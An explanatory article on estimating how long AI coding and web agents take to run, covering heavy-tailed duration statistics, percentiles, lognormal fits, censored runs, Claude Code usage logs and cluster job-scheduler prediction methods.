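# Estimating how long AI agents take on tasks: duration distributions, time horizons and uncertainty

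## Agent run time, human task time and the statistics of durations

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a terminal or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. The harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that runs the loop and the tools. An agent's run time is the clock time from when it starts a task until it stops. Run times vary widely, even between two runs of the same agent on the same task. Most runs finish quickly and a few go on for hours.

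People use run-time estimates to set deadlines, timeouts and budgets. A deadline should be a time by which the agent will almost certainly have finished, and a timeout, the limit after which software stops a run, should rarely stop one that is about to succeed. Both require a figure near the long end of past run times. A budget for a month of runs depends on their total, so it requires the average, which can differ from that figure by a factor of ten in the same records. Sometimes another agent needs the estimate. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) describes manager agents that must choose between a fast method and a slower specialist, and notes that timing errors compound when one scheduler calls another.

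### Run time and task length

An agent's run time is easy to confuse with task length, which is the time a skilled person needs for the task. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed people and agents on 153 everyday online tasks, such as placing an order or booking an appointment on a live website. People took a median of 266 seconds, while an agent built on GLM-5 took a median of 1,734 seconds, more than six times as long. An agent built on GPT-5.4 was faster than the people, at 196 seconds, but largely because it gave up. It made a median of four tool calls and completed 6.5% of the tasks.

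METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents and states their "time horizons" in human hours, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. So human task time can't be converted into agent run time at a fixed ratio.

### Where the time goes

Generation is the easiest part of a run to calculate. A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and the usual formula, which *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses to simulate agents, is:

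generation time = delay before the first token + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work between September 2025 and June 2026. A typical call to the model in Codex produced 184 tokens at about 61 tokens per second after an estimated delay of 3.1 seconds, so it took about 6 seconds in total. The agents made an average of 8.8 model calls per turn, where a turn is the agent's work between two human messages.

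The speed in the formula depends on the equipment as well as the model. Garikaparthi gives the example of generating 200 tokens of code, which takes 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An estimate from one setting can therefore be off by a factor of five in another. For this reason, METR does not publish agent run times.

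Tool time is each tool's delay multiplied by the number of calls to it, summed over the tools, as long as the calls run one after another. Estimates of its share vary widely. In the developers' logs, tools took 59.8% of the time within turns and generation took 41.0% (the two overlap slightly). Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran two open-weight models through Claude Code on five benchmarks and found that the model took 71–98% of the time and tools took 2–29%. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers' agents compile real projects and run long test suites, though the models and hardware also differed. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, the tools and their environments took most of the run time or about as much as the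 model. In the most extreme case, an agent that carries out machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running the experiments, so doubling the speed of the model would shorten its run by at most 5%.

Some measurements also leave out setup time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) included the time to set up the agent and its container (the isolated environment it works in), which was 31–48% of the total. Users wait through setup too, so anyone giving an estimate should state when timing starts.

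External tools usually respond quickly but are occasionally very slow. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions, *SPORK* (2026) reports a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. People are slower still. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the next human message took up 92.3% of the time sessions were open. The median session lasted 5.1 minutes from opening to close, while the mean was 8.2 hours because developers left some sessions open for days. These waits between turns are not run time, but a log that records only when a session opened and closed includes them. Shorter waits within a turn, such as when an agent pauses for permission to run a command, do count as run time.

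Retries are the hardest part to foresee. In one of Yuan and colleagues' set-ups, Gemma 4 with its reasoning mode off attempted 2,757 file edits on data-analytics tasks, and 95.4% of them failed. It averaged 108.8 rounds of tool use per task, compared with 18.0 with reasoning on, and one run reached 786 rounds, though the tasks themselves did not require that many.

### Skewed durations and how to describe them

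In the developers' logs, the median turn took 38.3 seconds and the mean turn took 4.3 minutes, nearly seven times as long. Durations like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very long ones are rare but account for much of the total time. The tail has several causes. A run's length cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. It is also roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, and when uncertain factors multiply, bad luck adds far more minutes than equally good luck saves. Each failure adds output to read and another attempt that may fail. Finally, a few tool calls are very long. Only 4% of the calls in the logs lasted over a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time.

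Percentiles describe such data without being distorted by extreme values. P50 is the median, and P90 and P99 are the durations that 90% and 99% of runs do not exceed. For the developers' turns, P90 was 6.4 minutes and P99 was 43.9 minutes, so a timeout of 6.4 minutes would have cut off one turn in ten. The mean is still the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total. At a mean of 4.3 minutes, a thousand turns take about 72 hours, while multiplying the median instead would give fewer than 11 hours.

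The geometric mean of a set of durations is calculated by averaging their logarithms and then undoing the log. On a log scale, equal distances are equal ratios, so 5 minutes is as far from 10 as 10 is from 20, and one very long run raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. Runs of 5, 10, 20 and 160 minutes have an ordinary mean of about 49 minutes and a geometric mean of 20.

The geometric standard deviation (geometric SD) expresses spread as a factor. It is the standard deviation of the logged durations, converted back from the log scale. A geometric SD of 1.34 means that a typical run lies within a factor of 1.34 of the centre, so between 7.5 and 13.4 minutes for a centre of 10. The 1.34 comes from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, in which Smékal (2026) ran one model 15 times at each of many settings on coding tasks. Smékal measured cost in dollars, so using 1.34 for minutes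 assumes that run time varies by the same factor as cost. In the same data, the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, which supports stating spread as a factor.

A duration is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Many independent factors multiplied together tend towards this shape, which makes it a reasonable first guess for run times. It also makes percentiles easy to compute from two numbers:

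P90 = median × (geometric SD)^1.28

If durations are lognormal, P90 is the median multiplied by the geometric SD raised to the power 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The exponent is 1.64 for P95 and 2.33 for P99. With a median of 10 minutes and a geometric SD of 1.34, P90 is about 14.5 minutes and P99 is about 20 minutes.

The developers' turns are far more spread out, which makes them useful for checking the lognormal. Their median and P90 imply a geometric SD of about 6. With that spread, the formula predicts a P99 of 41.9 minutes, close to the recorded 43.9. It does worse on the mean, predicting 3.2 minutes when the actual mean is 4.3. The rarest turns must therefore be longer than the lognormal predicts, so using it to estimate P99.9 would be unwise.

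### When the records give only ranges

Many published figures are grouped data, which give the number of runs in each range and nothing finer. Suppose 100 runs fall out like this:

| Run time | Runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 30 | 70 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 20 | 90 |
| Over 60 minutes | 10 | 100 |

The median is the 50th run, which is ten runs into the 30 in the 5–15 minute range, or a third of the way through. Spreading those runs evenly over the range puts the median at 5 + 10 × ⅓ = 8.3 minutes. Spreading them evenly on a log scale gives 5 × 3^⅓ = 7.2 minutes, which is usually the better estimate for skewed durations because runs cluster towards the short end of each range. The choice matters more in wider ranges. For example, P80 is 37.5 minutes by the first method and 30 by the second. P90 is 60 minutes by either method, because exactly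 90 runs took an hour or less.

The table doesn't determine P95 or the mean, because the last range has no upper end. Putting every run at the bottom of its range shows that the mean is at least 10.5 minutes, but the ten runs in the last range could be any length above its lower end, so the mean has no upper limit. Fitting a lognormal gives estimates only by assuming the shape of the distribution. A curve through the 5- and 15-minute boundaries puts P95 at 73 minutes, and one through the 15- and 60-minute boundaries puts it at 117. The first curve also puts P90 at 44 minutes when the true figure is 60, so 117 is the better guess, but it is still a guess because nobody timed the runs in the last range.

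### Runs that a limit cut short

A censored run is one that was cut off before it finished, so its recorded duration is only a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues stopped their web agents after 30 minutes, which cut off 2.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, 17.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 48.4% of GLM-5's. Haiku's reported P90 of about 17 minutes is reliable. Sonnet's is 1,829 seconds, which is the limit plus a little overhead, so the true P90 could be 31 minutes or three hours.

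The median can still be measured as long as fewer than half the runs are censored. GLM-5 barely meets this condition. Its median is 29 minutes, and if three more of its 153 runs had timed out, the median would have reached the 30-minute limit. The mean is biased by any censoring. Counting each cut-off run as 30 minutes makes the mean too low, and dropping those runs usually makes it lower still, because they are the longest.

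If every run has the same time limit, ordinary percentiles below the limit are fine. In real logs the cutoffs often vary, because a user might stop one run at 10 minutes and a timeout might end another at 30. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, accounts for this. At each finishing time, it calculates what share of the runs still under observation finished then. For example, suppose four of six runs finished, at 4, 8, 12 and 20 minutes, and the other two were cut off at 10 and 30. Three runs were still under observation just before the 12-minute mark, and one of them finished then, so the share at 12 minutes is one third.

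- At 4 minutes one of six runs finishes, which leaves 5/6 still running.
- At 8 minutes one of the remaining five finishes, which leaves 5/6 × 4/5 = 67%.
- The run cut off at 10 minutes now drops out of the count, without counting as finished.
- At 12 minutes one of the remaining three finishes, which leaves 67% × 2/3 = 44%.

The share of runs still going first falls below half at 12 minutes, so the estimated median is 12 minutes. Dropping both censored runs would have given 10, and treating them as finished would have given 11. P90 can't be estimated because the estimate stops at the last observation, and 22% of runs are still going after 20 minutes.

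The method assumes that runs are cut off for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have taken. This holds for a fixed timeout, but not when a user kills runs that look stuck, in which case the estimate will be too short.

A run that ends early because the agent failed still has a complete run time, and whether to include it depends on the question. Estimating when the agent will stop requires both passed and failed runs, but estimating how long a success takes requires only the passed ones. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4's median run time was 437 seconds for tasks it passed and 188 seconds for those it failed. GLM-5 took longer on failures, with a median of 1,829 seconds compared with 1,089 for passes.

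Time limits can also change how an agent behaves. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents that built simulations of living tissue had four hours, could check the time remaining, and could not start new simulations in the last ten minutes. The median run with the model GPT-6.1 Sol took 70 minutes, and only 4 of the 225 runs reached the limit, so there is hardly any censoring to correct. But an agent that knows its deadline may pace itself to fit. Natural run time is the run time without any time limit or requested duration. To measure it, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) removed the time caps and budgets that its benchmarks normally impose.

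### Three sources of uncertainty

A duration estimate can be wrong because durations vary between runs of the same task, because they vary between tasks, or because there is too little data. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

An agent's run time on the same task varies from run to run, so even perfect knowledge of past runs cannot predict it exactly. *AgentSpy* (2026) tested whether a monitoring tool slows agents down, using ten runs per condition. The standard deviation of run time ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the monitored agent had the lower median. The tool only adds work, so it cannot have caused this difference, and the variation between runs was larger than the effect under study.

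Variation between tasks is usually much larger than variation between repeats of the same task. The developers' logs, which mix small questions with day-long builds, have a geometric SD of about 6, while Smékal's repeats of one task at one setting had one of 1.34. With a median of 10 minutes, these imply P90s of about 100 minutes and 14.5 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and one is in dollars, but the gap would remain even if both were considerably off. Most of the spread in a mixed log therefore comes from differences between tasks, so knowing more about a task can reduce the uncertainty in its estimate.

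The third source shrinks as records accumulate, though slowly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six pairings of agent and model the same machine-learning task 52 times each. When they compared two pairings by the averages of three runs, the weaker one came out ahead in 28–44% of the possible draws. They scored quality, not time, but the same arithmetic applies to durations. By their rule, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)² runs on each side of the comparison. For log durations with a geometric SD of 1.34, that is about 3 runs of each agent to detect that one takes twice as long, and about 41 to detect that one takes 20% longer.

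Estimating a high percentile takes more data than estimating a median. With ten runs, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none exceeds the true P90, and then any P90 read off the data is too low. With a hundred runs, the chance that none exceeds the true P99 is about the same.

The bootstrap is a simple way to put a range on an estimate from limited data. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), a study of coding agents, applies it to 100 tasks by drawing 100 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recomputing the median. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the medians form the interval. It resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, which matters when the estimate is meant for a new task, because even 500 runs of the same five tasks give little evidence about a sixth.

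### Choosing the comparison group

Estimating a task's duration from past runs requires choosing which runs count as similar. A narrower group resembles the new task more closely but contains fewer runs. Suppose a team has logged 2,000 runs, 12 of which fixed the same kind of bug as the new task in the same code repository. The 2,000 runs give a stable P90 for a typical task, but the new task may not be typical. The 12 runs are the right kind of task, but their P90 depends on the one or two longest runs.

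Calls with the same label can have very different durations. Zhu and colleagues found that calls to Claude Code's command-line tool took anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, so knowing only that a call uses the command line doesn't help much in predicting how long it will take. They recommend looking at what the command does and how long it took recently.

A common compromise is to start from the wide group's centre and move towards the narrow group's as the narrow group gains runs. If four similar runs have a geometric mean of 20 minutes and the wide group has one of 8, equal weights on the log scale give about 12.6 minutes. The narrow group should get more weight when it contains more runs and when such groups differ more from one another, since there is little reason to split groups that hardly differ. Four runs give a poorer estimate of the spread than of the centre, so it is better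 to estimate the spread from many groups of the same width, by measuring how far runs typically fall from their own group's centre. The spread of the wide group as a whole would be too large because it includes the differences between groups.

The group should also match in model, harness and settings. On the same tissue-simulation studies, the smaller GPT-6 Luna took a median of 44 minutes and GPT-6.1 Sol took 70. On ClawBench, eight models running the same tasks in the same harness had median times from 196 to 1,734 seconds. A team that changes its model can still use its old records to tell which tasks are long, but the times in them apply only to the old agent.

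## Claude Code: run times recorded in everyday use

Anthropic has records of how everyone uses Claude Code, and several outside groups have collected smaller logs from its users. The runs in such a log are the broadest comparison group available for estimating how long a task will take, because they cover every kind of work that people give the agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records to measure how long Claude Code works without a person stepping in. It times each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The figures cover only interactive use, in which a person was there to type the next message.

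The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. P99.9, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It had fallen to about 42 minutes, or 56 times the median, by the time the study came out in February. Anthropic contrasts this with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, which measures human time rather than run time.

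### Why the median stayed still while the tail moved

A change in very few turns can move P99.9. Suppose one turn in 2,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and users then give the agent more long tasks, so that the share doubles to one in 1,000. P99.9 is now 45 minutes, but the median hardly changes because 99.95% of turns are the same as before.

Anthropic also thinks that new users held the median down because they tend to give the agent less freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that a typical prompt set off about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. The study rated expertise in the task, which differs from experience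 with the tool. If established users' turns were getting longer while newcomers kept adding short ones, the median could have stayed about the same.

A change in the mix of users can also move a percentile, even if no agent has changed. Suppose there are two groups with fixed habits. Among experienced users, 0.4% of turns last more than 30 minutes and 0.2% last more than 45, while new users' turns all last less than 30 minutes. If each group supplies half of the turns, 0.1% of all turns last more than 45 minutes, so P99.9 is 45 minutes. If enough new users then arrive to double the total number of turns, experienced users supply only a quarter of them, so 0.1% of all turns last more than 30 minutes and P99.9 drops to 30 minutes. The overall median doesn't change if both groups have the same median.

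A change in the mix of users may explain the dip in run times after mid-January, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests this, and also that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. It tested neither explanation. The newsletter Latent Space reads the same chart as showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which would mean that the model also affected run times. Following a fixed group of users through the period would help to separate these effects.

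The mix of tasks also changed. In the follow-up study, which covers October 2025 to April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. An estimate based on the October log would therefore reflect a different mix of tasks from April's.

### How much the top 0.1% can show

The study's finding that Claude Code "is working autonomously for longer" is based on P99.9, which reflects only a tiny fraction of turns, probably from unusual users with unusual projects. Nearly every percentile below P99 stayed about the same. Anthropic focused on the longest turns because it believes they reflect the most ambitious uses, which is reasonable for studying where usage is heading. The stable percentiles are more useful for estimating when an ordinary turn will end.

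The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone should have produced jumps, and infers that users' growing trust and improvements to the product also contributed. The argument is suggestive but weak, because the chart shows a seven-day average and users move to a new model over days or weeks, and both would smooth out a jump.

The study also lists reasons why turn length is a poor measure of how independently an agent works. A better model may do the same job faster, and helper agents working in parallel shorten a turn without reducing the work in it. One setting makes Opus 4.6 produce text 2.5 times as fast. Harder tasks, however, lengthen turns. The recorded figure reflects all these effects, and it covers only one company's product, used mostly for programming.

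### A fuller set of percentiles

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports more of the distribution, with a P50 of 1 minute, a P95 of 8 minutes, a P99 of 27 minutes and a P99.9 of 94 minutes. It uses Claude Code telemetry up to late April 2026 from client companies of Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software teams.

These four numbers are enough to test the lognormal. Fitting it to P50 and P95 gives a geometric SD of 8^(1/1.64), or about 3.5. Raising that to the powers 2.33 and 3.09 predicts the two higher percentiles:

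| | P50 | P95 | P99 | P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded (minutes) | 1 | 8 | 27 | 94 |
| Lognormal fitted to P50 and P95 | 1 | 8 | 19 | 50 |

The real tail is heavier than the fitted one. A team that used the fitted curve to set a timeout meant to stop one turn in a thousand would choose 50 minutes, but would stop about three in a thousand.

However, Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one, so turns of 10 seconds and 50 seconds can both be recorded as 1 minute. This distorts the median most. A fairer test subtracts the extra minute from the higher percentiles and uses Anthropic's median of 45 seconds. The lognormal then predicts 18 minutes at P99 and 50 at P99.9, still below the corrected records of 26 and 93. It would reach 93 minutes at P99.9 only if the true median were about 22 seconds.

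The post also labels these percentiles "session duration", but they are almost certainly turn durations. It defines a turn as agent activity between human inputs and a session as one continuous run of the program. The post's separate chart of turn durations shows a P99.9 of roughly 70 to 100 minutes, which fits the 94 minutes. Whole sessions also last far longer. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), a summary of a Microsoft study of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, gives a median of 4.2 minutes, a mean of 62.6 and a P90 of nearly three hours.

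The lognormal fits run times fairly well up to the 90th percentile, but poorly beyond it. The code editor Zed publishes response times for the agents that people run inside it, and its *Agent Metrics* (2026) puts Claude's P10 at 9.5 seconds, its median at 63.4 and its P90 at 438. The median is 6.7 times P10, and P90 is 6.9 times the median, close to the equal ratios that a lognormal predicts.

### Counting turns and counting time

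Percentiles of turns give a ten-second turn the same weight as a three-hour one. Someone who pays for machine time, or wants to know what agents are doing at a given moment, needs to weight each turn by its length.

In TraceLab, the University of Washington log of 43 developers described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls of under a second made up 61.3% of all calls but only 0.6% of total tool-call time.

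The published percentiles for whole turns give bounds on how much of the total time the short and long ones took. The shorter half of the developers' turns took at most 38.3 seconds each, and the mean over all turns was 4.3 minutes, so the shorter half accounts for at most about 7% of the total time. The longest 1% took at least 43.9 minutes each, so they account for at least 10%.

The lognormal gives a fuller picture. If turns are lognormal, half of all the time falls in turns longer than:

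median × e^((ln geometric SD)²)

If turn lengths are lognormal with the developers' median of 38.3 seconds and geometric SD of about 6, half of the agents' working time would fall in turns longer than 16 minutes, though only 3.6% of turns last that long. A person who looks in on a working agent at a random moment would, half the time, find it in a turn that lasts more than 16 minutes in total. Working time is probably even more concentrated in long turns, because the lognormal underestimates these developers' mean.

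### What the longest turns contain

Agents may spend much of a long turn waiting. In a small sample of turns longer than the 99.9th percentile, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test system to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

They also classified 341 of the longest sessions that built new features, and used the text of code changes to infer why each kind took so long. Work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of idle waits for test suites and data jobs. Work on connections to outside services ran long mainly because of the services themselves. Login and permission features had the least idle time. These reasons are partly guesswork, because descriptions of code changes seldom mention the cause of a delay.

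In Jellyfish's data, turns longer than P99.9 averaged 0.404 linked commits (saved sets of code changes), compared with 0.020 for turns below P90. Jellyfish presents the longest turns as the most productive, but that average means about 60% or more of them had no linked commit.

Tools take a large share of the time in these logs, partly because the agent is waiting for the user to answer. In the current TraceLab data, Zhu and colleagues attribute about 1,247 hours of Claude's tool time to its command-line tool, 664 hours to the tool for asking the user questions, and 239 hours to the tool for presenting plans for approval. The last two make up roughly 39% of all the tool time recorded for Claude.

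This also affects comparisons between logs. Anthropic ends a turn when Claude asks a question. According to SyFI's *Trace Atlas*, the online companion to TraceLab, the Washington group times a request from the user's message to the agent's final response, including tool waits. A question that Claude asks through a tool would then lengthen a turn in the Washington log but end it in Anthropic's. That may be one reason why the Washington log has a P99 of 43.9 minutes, while Anthropic's turns reach 42 minutes only at P99.9. Another may be that the Washington group logged its own research work, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their projects and habits may bias the data.

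Runs can last far longer than any of these percentiles. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (November 2026), a developer writing as rulestack described a single prompt that ran for 23 hours with the help of subagents, though this is one anecdote.

### Newer logs

Later logs show similar durations for the typical turn but different ones in the tail. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The P99.9 turn lasted almost an hour, but this figure rests on only about 230 turns, since the dataset has about 229,000 prompts.

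TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues' log, has grown since their June paper. In its newer tables, the median turn is 26 seconds instead of 38, and P99 is 37.1 minutes instead of 43.9. The tables don't show whether faster models or different contributors caused the change. A lognormal fitted to the new P50 and P90 predicts a P99 of about 44 minutes, which is too high, whereas the one fitted to Jellyfish's data gave a P99 that was too low. Because the error can go either way, a recorded percentile is better than a fitted one when the log is large enough to supply it.

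| Log | Data up to | Median | P90 | P99 | P99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code turns | February 2026 | 45 s | – | – | about 42 min |
| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code turns | April 2026 | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zed, Claude turns in its editor | June 2026 | 63 s | 7.3 min | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex turns | 2026 | 26 s | 5.5 min | 37.1 min | – |
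| Baumann and colleagues, turns with several agents | September 2026 | – | – | – | almost 1 h |

Jellyfish's P99.9 is more than twice Anthropic's. Jellyfish used later data that include idle gaps, and it did not separate interactive use from automated runs, which have nobody present to stop them early.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. That total combines many agents working in parallel and does not measure how long any one of them ran.

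### What a log can predict for a new task

Based on the logs, a turn will probably end within about a minute if all we know is that a person typed the request into a coding agent. The turn has roughly a one in ten chance of taking more than five to seven minutes, and a one in a hundred chance of taking more than about half an hour.

The same percentiles can help estimate how much longer a running turn will take. In Jellyfish's data, 5% of turns last more than 8 minutes and 1% last more than 27, so a turn that has already passed 8 minutes has about a 20% chance of passing 27. One that has passed 27 has about a 10% chance of passing 94. The estimate of the time remaining should therefore go up once a turn has run for a while, even though most turns are short.

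The logs are a much weaker guide to how long a whole task will take, because a turn can end before the task does. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5%. Interrupted turns are censored runs. The Kaplan-Meier method would not fully correct for them, because it assumes that censoring is unrelated to how long a run would have lasted, and in 17% of the interruptions Anthropic examined, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

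Interruptions could bias the tail of the distribution a lot but the median only a little. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. If all of those turns would otherwise have run for hours, the P95 without interruptions would also be hours, because 9% is more than the top 5%. The median would rise only to about the 55th percentile of the turns that ran to completion.

Turns also end early when Claude Code stops to ask a question. It stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stops itself, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). A hard task may therefore appear in the log as several turns of moderate length, with a user's decision between each. A typical session in Anthropic's follow-up study had about four turns. An estimate of the agent's total working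 time in such a session should add the mean turn lengths, not the medians.

Anthropic's logs also leave out non-interactive runs, which a script or schedule starts with nobody there to answer the agent. According to the follow-up study, these runs are a substantial share of activity. People need timeouts most for these runs, and the interactive percentiles are probably too short for them. The published percentiles also don't distinguish between kinds of request, so a question about a variable name gets the same forecast as an order to rebuild a payment system. A better forecast would require a log that links each duration to the work the user asked for.

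## Job schedulers: predicting run time from records of similar past jobs

Computing centres have long logged their jobs and how long each one took. The scheduler, the program that decides which waiting job gets the shared machines next, uses these logs to predict how long a new job will run, so that it can put short jobs ahead of long ones and start urgent jobs in time. It finds past jobs that share a feature with the new one, such as the user who submitted them, and bases its prediction on their run times. Schedulers for AI agents now apply the same method to model calls and tool calls.

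### Choosing among several groupings

In *3Sigma* (2018), Park and colleagues described a scheduler that groups past job records in several ways and keeps histograms of run times for each grouping. In *The Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (2021), Jajoo, Hu and colleagues rebuilt its predictor with groupings by application name, job name, owner, day and hour of submission, and processors and memory requested.

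Suppose Ana submits a sales report on Monday at 2 pm. Her past jobs typically took 12 minutes, past sales reports took 30, and past jobs from that hour of the week took 9. 3Sigma compares how well each grouping has predicted earlier jobs. If predictions from past sales reports have missed by 20% and the others by 60% or more, it uses the histogram of run times for past sales reports. A team with a few hundred logged agent runs could do the same in a spreadsheet by using each grouping to predict every run from the runs before it, then comparing the errors. With few records, a grouping can have the smallest errors by luck.

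Earlier schedulers reduced the run times of similar past jobs to a mean or median. Park and colleagues found this fragile because, in three large clusters, even the best predictors were off by a factor of two or more for 8–23% of jobs. 3Sigma gives the scheduler the whole histogram. Suppose half of the similar past jobs took 5 minutes, half took 25, and the deadline is 30 minutes away. A scheduler that has only the 15-minute mean may let the job wait 15 minutes, and half of such jobs would then finish late. A scheduler with the histogram would start the job within 5 minutes. On workloads based on the three clusters, 3Sigma missed fewer deadlines than a scheduler that used single-number estimates, and came close to one with perfect predictions.

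The spread of possible run times doesn't always matter. If one machine runs each job to the end and the aim is the shortest average completion time, a scheduler does best by running jobs in order of mean run time, shortest first, unless it can learn more about a job along the way.

### How well the groupings predict

The best way to group past jobs differs between clusters. Kuchnik, Park and colleagues (2019), in *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical*, tested 3Sigma's predictor on logs from three clusters. On Mustang, a Los Alamos machine with five years of records, grouping by user and number of tasks requested did as well as using every feature. Grouping by number of tasks alone lowered accuracy by 6.5%, and grouping by hour and weekday of submission lowered it by more than 25%. On a Google cluster, the useful feature was the application's identity, derived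 from the program's name and parameters.

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between users and between days. The ten busiest users submitted 78.9% of the jobs on Mustang. On Bridges, a Pittsburgh machine with about 4,000 users, 42% of users submitted fewer than ten jobs each, so the predictor had few past jobs to use for them. When Kuchnik and colleagues removed the 20 most active users, accuracy fell sharply on both machines. The average error also varied more than fortyfold from one day to the next.

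On Mustang, the predictor needed about a million records, or 850 days, to match the accuracy it reached with the full log. Most teams will never log a million agent runs, and they probably don't need to, since a team with ten kinds of task has far fewer groups to fill than a national laboratory. Still, the Mustang result is a reason to be wary of groups that have only a few weeks of records.

Jajoo and colleagues measured 3Sigma's errors on logs from the investment firm Two Sigma and on two Google logs. The median error was 37% of the true run time on the Two Sigma logs, and 21% and 72% on the Google logs. The 90th percentiles, in the same order, were 476%, 295% and 1,928%. A prediction ten times too long counts as a 900% error, but one ten times too short counts as only 90%, even though it is the short prediction that causes a missed deadline. Measuring errors as ratios, or on a logarithmic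 scale, treats both mistakes equally.

Accurate predictions also matter less when a cluster is lightly loaded. Kuchnik and colleagues added random errors to the predictions in a simulated cluster and saw no effect when every job fitted at once, because the scheduler never had to choose between jobs. Under heavy load, larger errors lengthened the waits but had less effect on the total work completed.

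### Running an informative step first

Average run times are a weak guide when jobs of the same kind differ widely. *LLMSched* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied applications that chain together several model calls and tools. With Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, a sorting application took from 10 to nearly 300 seconds. A code-writing application took 2 to 50 seconds, and a planning application, in which the model chooses tools for a task and then runs them, took 1 to 116. The number of stages also varied, from 3 to 15 for code writing, because the application revises its code until the tests pass or it reaches a limit.

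In one example, two jobs arrive together. Planning jobs average 15 seconds and code-writing jobs average 9, so a scheduler that favors the shorter average runs the code-writing job first. But this code-writing job takes 5 seconds and this planning job takes 3. Run in that order, they finish at 5 and 8 seconds, a mean completion time of 6.5 seconds. In the opposite order, they finish at 3 and 8 seconds, a mean of 5.5.

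The averages don't show this, but the planning job's first stage does. In that stage, which takes 2 seconds, the model lists the tools it will use. From this list, the scheduler can work out that only a second of work remains, so it lets the planning job finish. LLMSched reduces the mean to 5 seconds because the code-writing job starts using the model while the planning job's tool is still running.

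Running the first stage early can raise the mean completion time. If the planning job had needed 30 seconds, the scheduler would have set it aside after 2 seconds, then finished the code-writing job at 7 seconds and the planning job at 35, for a mean of 21. Running the code-writing job first would have given a mean of 20. Without any overlap, running the first stage early therefore lowers the mean by a second when the planning job is short and raises it by a second when it is long, so it helps on average only if short planning jobs are more common than long ones.

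In most applications, the first stage gives only a statistical clue about the rest. LLMSched therefore uses a Bayesian network, which here is a table of the probability of each duration of a later stage, given the durations of the earlier ones. Zhu, Chen and colleagues sorted each stage's past durations into at most six ranges and counted how often the ranges occurred together. In code writing, the durations of two stages had a correlation of nearly 0.9, partly because each round revises the previous round's code and so produces a similar amount of text.

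An invented set of 100 past jobs shows how the estimate narrows:

| First stage | Jobs | Rest finished within a minute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 10 seconds or more | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All jobs | 100 | 62 | 62% |

Before the job starts, there is a 62% chance that the part after the first stage will take less than a minute, which is not much help. That chance rises to 90% if the first stage is short and falls to 20% if it is long.

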